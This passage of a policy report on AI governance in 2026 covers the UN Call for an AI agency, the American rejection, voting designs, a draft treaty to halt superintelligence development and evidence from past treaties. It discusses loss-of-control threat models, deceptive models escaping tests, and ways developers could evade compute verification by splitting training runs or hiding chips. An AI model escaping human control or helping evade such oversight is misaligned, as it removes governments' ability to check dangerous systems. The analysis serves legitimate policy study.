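The Call began with 22 signatures, from leaders of 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed) and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. Most were European, but the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa also signed, as did ministers from Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Call remained open for signature, and the number of political leaders asking for an international AI agency later passed 30.

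According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the launch. India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil were also absent. The launch list included none of the five permanent members of the Security Council and neither of the two countries that dominate frontier AI.

The signatories had some leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Germany supplies the mirrors and lasers for those machines. The European Commission can restrict sales of a model in 27 countries. The Emirates are building some of the largest data centres outside the United States and China, though they need American chips for them. But the Call does not threaten to use any of this leverage. In Chesterman's terms, it tells "UN member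 states" what to do without explaining why the United States and China, the two that matter most, would do it.

### The American rejection

Trump replied in his speech to the General Assembly on September 22. He ruled out American support for any "globalist scheme" to govern the technology, and he promised to encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In the same debate, Guterres asked for a risk management framework with independent oversight. President Lula of Brazil accused a handful of companies of running a race without ethical limits. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more worried that AI's benefits would be unequal. By the UN's count, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier.

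The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency, argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes knowledge of cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to get. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the members and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation describes the Chinese position as the opposite of the American one.

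The American government thus opposed an idea that the heads of two leading American AI companies were supporting in the same room. This suggests that Washington does not simply speak for its AI industry. It also shows that the companies' support achieves little internationally unless they can persuade their own government.

China gives up little by supporting UN governance while the United States is certain to refuse it. Nobody will know how much international governance China would accept until someone offers it an agreement that includes inspections of Chinese data centres.

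The Security Council can impose binding measures, so in theory it could do much more than hold a briefing. But the United States and China could each use their veto to protect their own companies.

### What followed in the autumn

On October 13 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a narrower international body, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). It would oversee standards for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks, and keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually become public. The scientists wanted developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first, without waiting for the new body. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures.

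LeCun's diagnosis is a weak argument against the scientists' proposal. Aviation authorities also investigate engineering failures, and a common register would help developers learn from one another's mistakes even if no AI ever threatened humanity.

European Commission President von der Leyen had signed the Call for a new institution, but less than three weeks later her technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. Both could be right about Europe's legal powers, but the Act can't force an American company to let inspectors into a laboratory in California.

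Until October 11, the US government blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests. The institute has some of the best evaluators in the world, but the US government could still shut it out. An international institution that relied on companies' consent would have the same weakness.

France followed with its own initiative, President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, on November 10. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it and promised to have ways of shutting their systems down. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the call lacked means of enforcement. Like the White House Accord, the Paris Call is voluntary, so the year's diplomacy had produced two sets of promises from companies but no new power to check them.

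### Altman's agency and his American forum

Altman has proposed more than one kind of international body. In May 2023, he and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. He returned to the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, adding that such a body should be able to respond quickly to changing circumstances. According to Gizmodo, he and Pachocki wrote in June that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. Anthropic had said a week earlier that a slowdown would probably be good if it could be arranged.

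By July, Altman was calling for an international forum, led by the United States, to set global standards for AI. Critics objected that this would leave out the UN. Such a forum would also give power to different people than a body like the IAEA would. The IAEA answers to a board of member states, and its staff owe their loyalty to the agency. In a US-led forum, American officials would presumably choose whom to invite and what to discuss, and American companies would supply most of the expertise.

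Through the forum, the US government could spread its standards abroad, and companies would face fewer conflicting rules. Intelsat began in a similar way, with a few allies and American control, and became less unequal as others caught up. But Intelsat could run satellites without the Soviet Union, while a safety standard that China ignores does nothing about one of the two main sources of danger. China is unlikely to accept rules that an American forum wrote without it.

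Leaving out the UN would also exclude most of the people who have no say now. That objection is strong against a forum that claims to govern AI for the world, but weaker against a technical club that only agrees on how to test for dangerous abilities, as long as the club publishes its tests and lets other countries use them.

### How to share out the votes

Anyone designing a world body must decide how much each state's vote counts. Three simple rules give very different results. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate of computing power in AI clusters, which Gomes cites.

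| | One vote per UN member | Votes by population | Votes by AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 4% | About 75% |
| China | 0.5% | 17% | About 15% |
| Everyone else | 99% | 79% | About 10% |

The United States would have almost no influence under the first two rules and complete control under the third, even if decisions needed a two-thirds majority. To give China a veto under the third rule, the founders would have to require more than 85% of the votes, because the United States and everyone else have 85% between them. But then the United States and China, with 90%, could decide everything without anyone else.

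The founders could add a second condition, such as the consent of half the member states. The United States, China and the rest of the world could then each block a decision. This is probably the only arrangement that all three might accept, and it would suit a body that sets standards slowly. It would work badly in an emergency, because a single refusal would prevent action. Governments could reverse the rule for emergencies, so that an inspection or a short pause would go ahead unless a large majority stopped it.

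The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, already works this way on paper. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the 41-member executive council within 12 hours can stop it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, also routinely visits private chemical plants, which makes it a closer match for AI than an agency that deals mostly with state-controlled nuclear sites.

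The Convention also shows one way to persuade a powerful state to join. Its members restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which ran Responsible Care, warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect.

However, no member has ever demanded one of the short-notice inspections, and US law allows the president to refuse one on national security grounds. The United States had also decided to destroy most of its chemical weapons before the treaty existed, so it was giving up weapons it no longer much wanted, whereas its government plainly wants frontier AI.

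### Landemore's citizens' assembly

All these bodies would give seats to governments, and many governments do not represent their people. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposes a global citizens' assembly on AI, independent of governments and AI companies. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, much as courts choose jurors. The members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the subject in small groups over weeks or months, and vote on recommendations.

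Landemore's general case for lotteries is that elections favour people who are rich, confident or well connected, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance. She also argues that a varied group often solves problems better than a group of similar experts, because its members notice different things. This claim is plausible for questions such as who should benefit from AI, but less so for technical ones, such as whether a test can detect a deceptive model, where an assembly would have to rely on the experts it heard.

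The lottery would distribute seats very differently from a body of states. An assembly of 100 people drawn from the whole world would have, on average, about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. Kenya has about 0.7% of the world's people, so the chance that no Kenyan would be chosen is 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%. An assembly of 1,000 would have an average of seven Kenyans, but it would need many more interpreters and much more money.

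AI companies have tried smaller versions. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to test ways for the public to influence its models' behaviour, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write. The companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers. The independence Landemore demands would address the companies' control over the questions, but would make it harder to ensure that they act on the answers.

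Citizens' assemblies have had most effect when a government agreed in advance to take them seriously. Ireland's parliament asked 99 citizens to consider the constitutional ban on abortion. They recommended change, and in 2018 the government held a referendum that ended the ban. In France, Macron promised to pass on the proposals of 150 citizens on climate change "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. A global assembly of 100 people presented its conclusions to the UN climate conference in 2021, with no visible effect on the negotiations.

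Landemore's assembly could go ahead without the United States or China, so neither could block it by refusing to join, though China could stop its citizens from taking part freely. Neither government would have to listen to it, and it would have influence only if people came to see its views as better evidence of what humanity wants than the statements of presidents and chief executives. Whoever paid for it, wrote its questions and chose its experts would also have considerable power. OpenAI has said that "society must answer" how far AI should go. It could give that statement some substance by promising in advance to follow an independent assembly's answer, or at least to explain publicly why it would not.

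### Whether the companies are playing for time

Some critics suspect that talk of world bodies helps companies avoid laws that could bind them now. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said of the September Call that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thinks governments are losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He wants them to enforce European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison for executives and fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, also wants every country to act at once, by introducing licences and liability and shutting out companies that fail basic safety requirements.

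OpenAI's record gives the critics some support. In 2023, while Altman was recommending an agency like the IAEA, the company was lobbying the EU to soften parts of the AI Act, as *Time* reported that June. Brockman, OpenAI's president, later helped fund a political group that campaigned against the legislator who had written New York's RAISE Act. A company gives up nothing by supporting an agency that is far in the future, and this one could be decades away, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 24 years after the Baruch Plan.

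The companies can reasonably reply that an American law would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, so a company can sincerely want national rules and still think them insufficient. Amodei, for example, has asked for a federal law. The leaders who signed the Call also put their demands on companies and governments before the new institution. Nothing in the text requires anyone to wait for that institution, so a company could comply with the demand for independent evaluation now.

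National law and an international body also depend on each other more than this dispute suggests. Triolo's incident channel cannot work until each government makes its companies report incidents, and the IAEA relies on the records governments keep of their own nuclear material. A company that sincerely wants a world agency should therefore support a reporting law with substantial penalties in its own country now. If it lobbies against such a law while praising the agency, Spielkamp's suspicion is probably justified.

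## Designs for a treaty body that could halt AI development

The leaders who signed September's Call did not say what their proposed institution could do about a dangerous model. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt frontier AI, had already addressed that question in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Superintelligence means AI that is substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. Under the paper's draft treaty, the United States and China would ban large training runs everywhere and supervise smaller ones.

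### Why some people want a ban

Scher and colleagues start from the premise that automated training shapes a model's behaviour, so nobody can reliably give it a chosen goal or predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might kill everyone, and people would get no second attempt. In a 2023 survey, 38% of researchers from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task.

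A country that stopped alone would gain little. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want a worldwide ban. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, proposed in 2023 to combine a ban with a single international laboratory. Only that laboratory could lawfully develop advanced AI, so whoever controlled it would have enormous power.

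Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that trying to win the race is dangerous for three reasons. A rival might win, the winner might lose control of what it has built, and the race could start a war. War is a risk because AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could misjudge who is ahead. A government might shoot first if it thought a rival's AI was about to find its nuclear submarines. They think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American attempt to win could provoke it into racing. They advise Washington to improve AI safety both alone and with others, which is a milder proposal than a global ban.

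The case for a ban depends heavily on how likely extinction is. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people means an average of 800 million deaths. If a ten-year ban delayed medical advances that would have saved 3 million lives a year, 30 million people would die because of the delay. The ban would still be worthwhile if it had a one-in-twenty chance of preventing extinction, because it would save an average of 40 million lives. If the chance of extinction were only 0.1%, the average would fall to 8 million deaths, and the ban would cause more deaths than it prevented, unless one also counts the future generations who would never be born. The survey measures researchers' opinions, so it cannot establish which probability is right.

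### What the agreement would cover

The draft sets its limits by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Anyone may do it without permission |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve it beforehand and may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless the agency grants an exemption |

The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes that a model could cause large-scale harm, and at a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's plan. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it would have been illegal. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The agency could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

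The draft also covers any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

### Finding the chips and watching them

Governments would have 120 days to list all the covered clusters on their territory and put them in declared data centres. Owners could keep their chips. The largest sites should be easy to find, because a data centre with 100,000 chips needs big power lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues want every cluster above 10,000 chips monitored on the first day and every cluster above 100 chips monitored by day 100. Their timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline in their treaty text.

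Hidden chips would be a serious problem. Smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China, according to Scher and colleagues, and 1,000 of them could complete a banned training run in 12 days.

Inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear plants. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members.

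Inspectors in data centres would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Training requires chips to exchange far more data, so connecting them with slow cables can prevent most training while still letting them run models. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

### Banned research

The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, training across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. The agency would decide which of this work could continue under supervision. Members would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work.

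Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but consider it necessary here because better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's level each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the upper limit would produce a model that would take about 243 (3⁵) times as much computing power to train today.

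American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, so officials might be able to monitor them this way. But a few people with ordinary computers could work on an entirely different approach to AI, and inspectors would have little to find.

### Who would decide

An executive council would control the agency, and at first only the United States and China would sit on it. The council could add members, choose the agency's head and amend the treaty, but only by consensus. Other countries could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. India, for example, could sign the treaty and open its data centres without having a vote on amendments to its own obligations.

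Consensus would also protect the council's two members, the United States and China, from the agency. Any member could ask for a short-notice inspection, but the council would have to approve it, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. The United States and China would have to rely on routine monitoring of declared sites, their own spies and satellites, and the threat of acting alone. That may be realistic for two powers that distrust each other, but the agency could not restrain either of them against its will.

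### One training run, from declaration to decision

Suppose an Indian university wants to train a language model with 5 × 10²³ operations. Training would take about six days on 1,000 H100s.

1. The university uses a data centre that India has already declared, since 1,000 chips could not lawfully be anywhere else.
2. India reports the planned run to the agency, with all the code and training data and an estimate of the operations.
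3. Inspectors check at the data centre that the code uses only techniques on the agency's approved list.
4. One American and one Chinese inspector each decide whether to approve the run in writing.
5. If both approve, training begins. The agency can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities.
6. The agency can test the finished model. If it is more capable than expected for its size, the agency can lower the limits for everyone.

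If either inspector refuses, the run does not start. India could complain to the council, but the country whose inspector had refused could block any decision there. The draft does not require inspectors to give reasons, so one could refuse to protect a domestic company from competition. A duty to publish reasons, and an appeal to a panel without American or Chinese members, would reduce that danger with little loss of safety.

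### What happens to a state that refuses

A country that stayed out of the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If it built a banned system, members could impose sanctions, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member with "credible evidence" could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. That member would have to state its aims publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and it could not take territory or overthrow the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

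A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to destroy or surrender its covered chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it withdrew, the other members could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work.

### Which verification tools exist

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 tools for controlling AI through its hardware. The simplest are ready, but those that could do most to verify a treaty are not.

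| What inspectors want to know | Tool | Condition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the large data centres? | Site visits and power records | Ready |
| Are the chips training a model? | Patterns in power and network use | Works with a cooperative owner, untested against a determined cheat |
| Where is a particular chip? | Timed signals | Needs engineering but no new science |
| How many operations has a chip done? | A tamper-resistant counter on the chip | No working prototype |
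| Was the declared run the real one? | Saved stages of training that inspectors recompute | Needs research |
| Have all the governments approved a run? | A shared cryptographic lock | Speculative |

Timed signals work because nothing travels faster than light. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the signal took at most two milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 600 km from the server.

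Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be unbreakable. A government laboratory could open a chip and alter it, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical, and inspectors could check a sample for signs of tampering. A back door added to the design before production would be more dangerous because every chip would contain it.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the counters and another four years to get them into wide use. By then, factories in more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and the companies and states that could impose the counters today would have less leverage.

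Until the counters exist, people would have to do much of the checking. If every site needed one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at all hours, and each post took five people to fill, 1,000 sites would require 10,000 inspectors, compared with the roughly 300 the IAEA has.

Developers could also cheat by dividing their work. Ansari describes an analysis showing that a developer could in theory disguise a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations as 58 runs of 10²², the size below which Scher and colleagues would require no approval. Developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the models' adjustable numbers) on computers scattered across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Nobody knows whether this method can keep up with the frontier. If further research into it were banned, developers could still use what has already been published.

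### Progress and political will

Scher and colleagues concede that a sudden advance could make their limits obsolete. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress. In an emergency, the agency's head could lower the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members agreed to keep it.

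Scher and colleagues also assume in their draft that existing models are too weak to help much in building better ones. That was reasonable in August 2025, but METR has since found that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Scher and colleagues say that once AI can do much of the work of developing AI, governments must control how people use existing models as well as who trains new ones, which would require more intrusive checks. In a July 2026 version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still described the plan as technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. METR's finding makes that claim hard to accept unless the plan includes the more intrusive checks.

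They also accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign, and that the United States would give up its lead by signing. They suggest the two countries begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. The countries would later set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs. Trump and Xi's incident channel covers a small part of this plan. Given Trump's hostility to international control, the later stages would probably need a different president or a frightening accident.

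### How the agreement would end

A ban justified by an emergency could outlast it, leaving the United States and China with special powers for no good reason. Scher and colleagues set no time limit. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a several-year record of solving the control problem and experts agree that their methods work, but the treaty text does not include these conditions. The council would decide when to lift the ban, so either country could keep it in force indefinitely.

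Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specified how members would know when the treaty had achieved its purpose. Writing such a condition for AI is difficult. A panel of experts could decide when it had been met, but they might weigh the dangers differently from the governments bound by their decision. A period without accidents would be easy to verify, but it would show little about what would happen once the limits were lifted. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident on purpose.

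Finke therefore recommends a ban that lasts for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | No limit | Five years |
| What if members can't agree on relaxing it? | The ban continues | They extend it by two years or end it |
| How much notice must a member give to leave? | 12 months, after which it may keep no large AI clusters | Four months |

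The four-month figure is based on the fastest recent construction of a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead of that country.

Each plan favours whoever benefits from deadlock. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a country that wanted to keep its privileges could refuse every proposal to lift the ban. Under Finke's, a country that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke recognises that companies could spend the five years buying chips and lobbying against an extension. The counters in Ansari's review would take between five and a half and eight years to come into wide use, so Finke's agreement might end before inspectors had their best tools. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Miotti and colleagues, calls for a 20-year ban, which would leave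 enough time but would also let the enforcers keep their powers for much longer.

The founders could set the ban to expire after a fixed term unless a majority of all member countries voted to renew it. This would give countries without a council seat some leverage over the United States and China, which would run the agency, but those two could still end the ban by leaving.

### Whether the agreement would entrench its enforcers

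Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse powers to track researchers and centralise computers, but argue that the alternative is worse because, without a ban, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. If an unregulated race would end that way, this is a good reason to prefer their treaty, but it does not explain why the treaty needs a council of two. They defend that choice separately, arguing that a small council can act quickly and that no agreement would work without the United States and China. Speed matters for stopping a training run but much less for budgets, amendments and renewal, so other countries could vote on those without causing dangerous delays.

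Ansari reports further worries about control through hardware. Large AI companies could influence the regulator and use licences to shut out smaller rivals and universities. Countries that import their chips will resist any system that lets a foreign government turn those chips off. Scher and colleagues suggest off switches as an optional addition that would let the United States and China each permanently disable the other's clusters. That would be less violent than bombing, but most other countries would have no protection against either of them.

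The permission to use force is the weakest part of the design. Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force anyway if they believed a rival was about to build something that could kill everyone, and that written rules would make its use more predictable and limited. But the attacking state would itself judge whether the evidence justified an attack. The council would review the attack only afterwards, and because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself. The draft bases the right to attack on self-defence under the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a technology that might become dangerous later. A country that never signed the treaty would not have consented to these rules.

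Using force could also cause the war that Rendall and colleagues fear. Counting chips under the treaty would reduce one cause of war by giving each side a better idea of what the other could do. But a government that expected an attack on its data centres might hide them or strike first. Russia, India and Pakistan all have nuclear weapons, so bombing any of them over a training run would be extremely dangerous. In practice, the threat would fall mainly on weaker countries, which are also the least likely to build superintelligence.

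## When reform and new institutions have worked

No government has tried the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, so the best evidence about its chances comes from other treaties. Researchers have measured what dozens of treaties achieved, how long international organisations survive, and how often protest movements succeed.

### What treaties have achieved

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined the statistical research on agreements among three or more countries. Of the 224 studies it identified, 82 gave enough detail to analyse together, covering 53 treaties. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

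Some treaties may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was associated with less. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and expect few consequences if they break them.

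The team also compared four treaty features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement (specified penalties such as fines or expulsion). In treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. This suggests that an AI agency that can impose penalties would work better than a body that can only inform, such as the UN's scientific panel.

But the evidence that enforcement makes treaties more effective rests on only two treaties. Yun, in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*, reports that two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement provisions, and that none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. Anything else those two had in common could explain their better results, and this sample can't show whether enforcement would improve a security treaty.

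The measure also does not show how large an effect is. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and foreign investment, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A high score suggests that an effect is real, but the effect may be small. A treaty that cut a harm by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5, would score 4, while one that cut it by 20%, with a standard error of 10, would score only 2.

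One of the researchers told Nautilus that trade treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement provisions. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* offers a likely reason. Trade agreements exchange benefits, so a country that breaks its promise can lose the concessions it got in return. A government that tortures its own citizens takes nothing from its treaty partners, so they have less reason to react. In disarmament, one cheat endangers everybody, so governments want independent inspection.

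AI safety resembles disarmament in that a government could not sensibly respond to a rival's reckless training run with one of its own. But it could withhold chips or market access, which would give an AI treaty some of the reciprocity of trade treaties.

Smaller negotiating groups also did better, especially those of about five countries or fewer. Large meetings may weaken a text until everyone can accept it, or small groups may consist of countries that already agree. Effects were largest around the time of signing, much smaller after ratification and absent after a treaty came into force, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Hoffman, who wrote that account, thinks successful treaties work mainly by socialising governments and spreading norms. His colleague Mathieu Poirier suggested to Nautilus that the negotiations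 themselves may matter most, because they attract publicity and bring governments into contact. If so, the summits and dialogues of 2026 could have some effect before anyone signs a binding agreement, but that effect might fade.

Agreements without penalties can leave policy almost unchanged. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* describes interviews in four rich countries about a World Health Organization code on hiring health workers from abroad. Eleven months after the code was adopted, and again after four years, most interviewees reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result. The study explains this with three conditions that Hoffman and Røttingen had proposed for social treaties: the parties have an interest in complying, some institution rewards compliance or penalises breaches, and well-funded groups keep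 applying pressure.

### How long international organisations last

A treaty may create an organisation that keeps meeting but achieves little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Gray followed 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She classed an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard economic model predicted, and as a zombie if it still met but its members traded less than predicted. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

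Organisations were more likely to be active if their staff could make decisions without constant government approval, and if their headquarters were in a city where skilled people wanted to live. An AI agency would find it harder to recruit because the companies it inspected would compete for the same experts.

Trade is a crude measure of an organisation's usefulness. Gray herself points out that ECOWAS, a group of West African states, did little for free trade but became an effective peacekeeper. In a 2026 policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray instead compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its past record, and adds a category for organisations that are changing.

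Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, covered more organisations with a simpler measure. Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) no longer existed in 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about a fifth of them ended within ten years. The true life expectancy must be longer, because this average leaves out the organisations that survived.

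In nearly half of the cases counted as deaths, at least some of the work probably continued, because successors replaced 61 of these organisations and another 40 merged with or joined other bodies. The main weakness of the count is that it doesn't distinguish between thriving organisations and idle ones, and counts both as alive.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that states often prefer founding a new organisation to reforming an old one, whereas Jupille, Mattli and Snidal had argued that states create new bodies only as a last resort. Her count of defunct organisations does not settle the disagreement, because it excludes those that their members successfully reformed, and states may have tried to reform the others before replacing them.

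She also found that organisations with global membership survived better than regional ones, whereas Hoffman's team found that treaties from small forums achieved more. The first finding concerns survival and the second effectiveness, and together they suggest that a body can last without being effective. A UN agency might last for a century without restraining anyone. A few governments might agree on strict AI rules quickly, but the arrangement could then collapse when one of them changes its mind.

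### From promises to compliance

In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), the political scientists Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink compared 11 countries and described a common path by which governments come to respect human rights. A government represses its critics, denies the abuse, makes small concessions to quieten protest, accepts human rights in law and finally obeys that law. Activists at home supply information to allies abroad, who press the government to change.

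Many governments stopped at the legal promise. In *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), Risse, Ropp and Sikkink therefore asked what gets states and companies from promises to compliance. They proposed five conditions:

1. The state is democratic.
2. It has enough control of its territory to carry out its own decisions.
3. Whoever made the promise also controls the people who must keep it.
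4. Outsiders can hurt the state or company materially, for instance by withholding aid or custom.
5. It cares about its reputation with the people who are criticising it.

The last three apply most directly to companies. A frontier AI developer looks fairly open to pressure because it controls its own training runs and needs customers and scarce staff. It is much less open to pressure if it can raise money and sell its products regardless of what its critics think.

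This research gives no success rate, and scholars who already know how a case ended may easily see the right conditions in it. The 2013 book also has discouraging chapters on the two countries that matter most for AI. The United States returned to torture after 2001 although it had long accepted the ban, and China learned to resist foreign criticism.

### When protest succeeds

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, examines 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to remove a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. It counts a campaign as successful if the campaign achieved its stated goal within a year of its peak and clearly contributed to the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Nonviolent movements attracted far more people, and a ruler finds it harder to stay in power when workers strike and soldiers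 refuse orders.

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from about 65% in the 1990s to below 34% after 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, at about 8%. Recent nonviolent movements have been smaller at their peak and have relied more on street marches than on strikes, while governments have become better at dividing and outlasting them. Protest was already losing force before AI could replace many workers or soldiers, so the decline does not confirm the fear that rulers will stop needing their people.

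The dataset includes only campaigns that reached at least 1,000 participants, so it misses movements that the police crushed at the start, and its success rates are probably too high. People may also choose nonviolence where the government is already weak. The rates are for attempts to overthrow rulers, and a campaign for an AI licensing law asks for much less. It might therefore succeed more often, but it would also have more trouble getting people to strike.

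### The nine cases side by side

The table covers the five historical cases and four groups of efforts to govern AI, up to early December 2026.

| Case | Who pressed? | With what leverage? | Who verified? | Could the powerful leave or retaliate? | How long did it take? | Who gained a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Ministers, MPs and rival merchants | A rescue loan and an expiring charter | The Treasury, then the Board of Control | It could not leave, but it had friends in Parliament | 11 years to ministerial control, 85 to the end of Company rule | Ministers and MPs, but no Indians |
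| Atlantic slave trade | Abolitionists, then the British government | Petitions and votes at home, money and warships abroad | The navy and the mixed courts | Traders changed flags, and the United States refused searches | 20 years to the British ban, about 60 more abroad | Partner governments, through their judges, but no captives |
| Nuclear and chemical self-regulation | Executives who feared another disaster | Insurance, peers and a regulator for nuclear plants, but little for chemical firms | INPO and the NRC for nuclear plants, the chemical firms themselves until 2005 | Nuclear operators needed a licence, while chemical firms could leave | Under a year for INPO, over four for Responsible Care | Nobody outside the industries |
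| Atomic energy | The United States, later with the Soviet Union | Nuclear assistance, alliances and sanctions | IAEA inspectors | Yes, and North Korea left | 11 years to the IAEA, 24 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Governments on the IAEA's board |
| Intelsat | European governments, once Washington had chosen to share control | Ground stations and a promised renegotiation | The members, as joint owners | The Soviet Union founded a rival | 2 years to agree, 9 more to end the American veto | Governments that paid, with a little for poorer ones |
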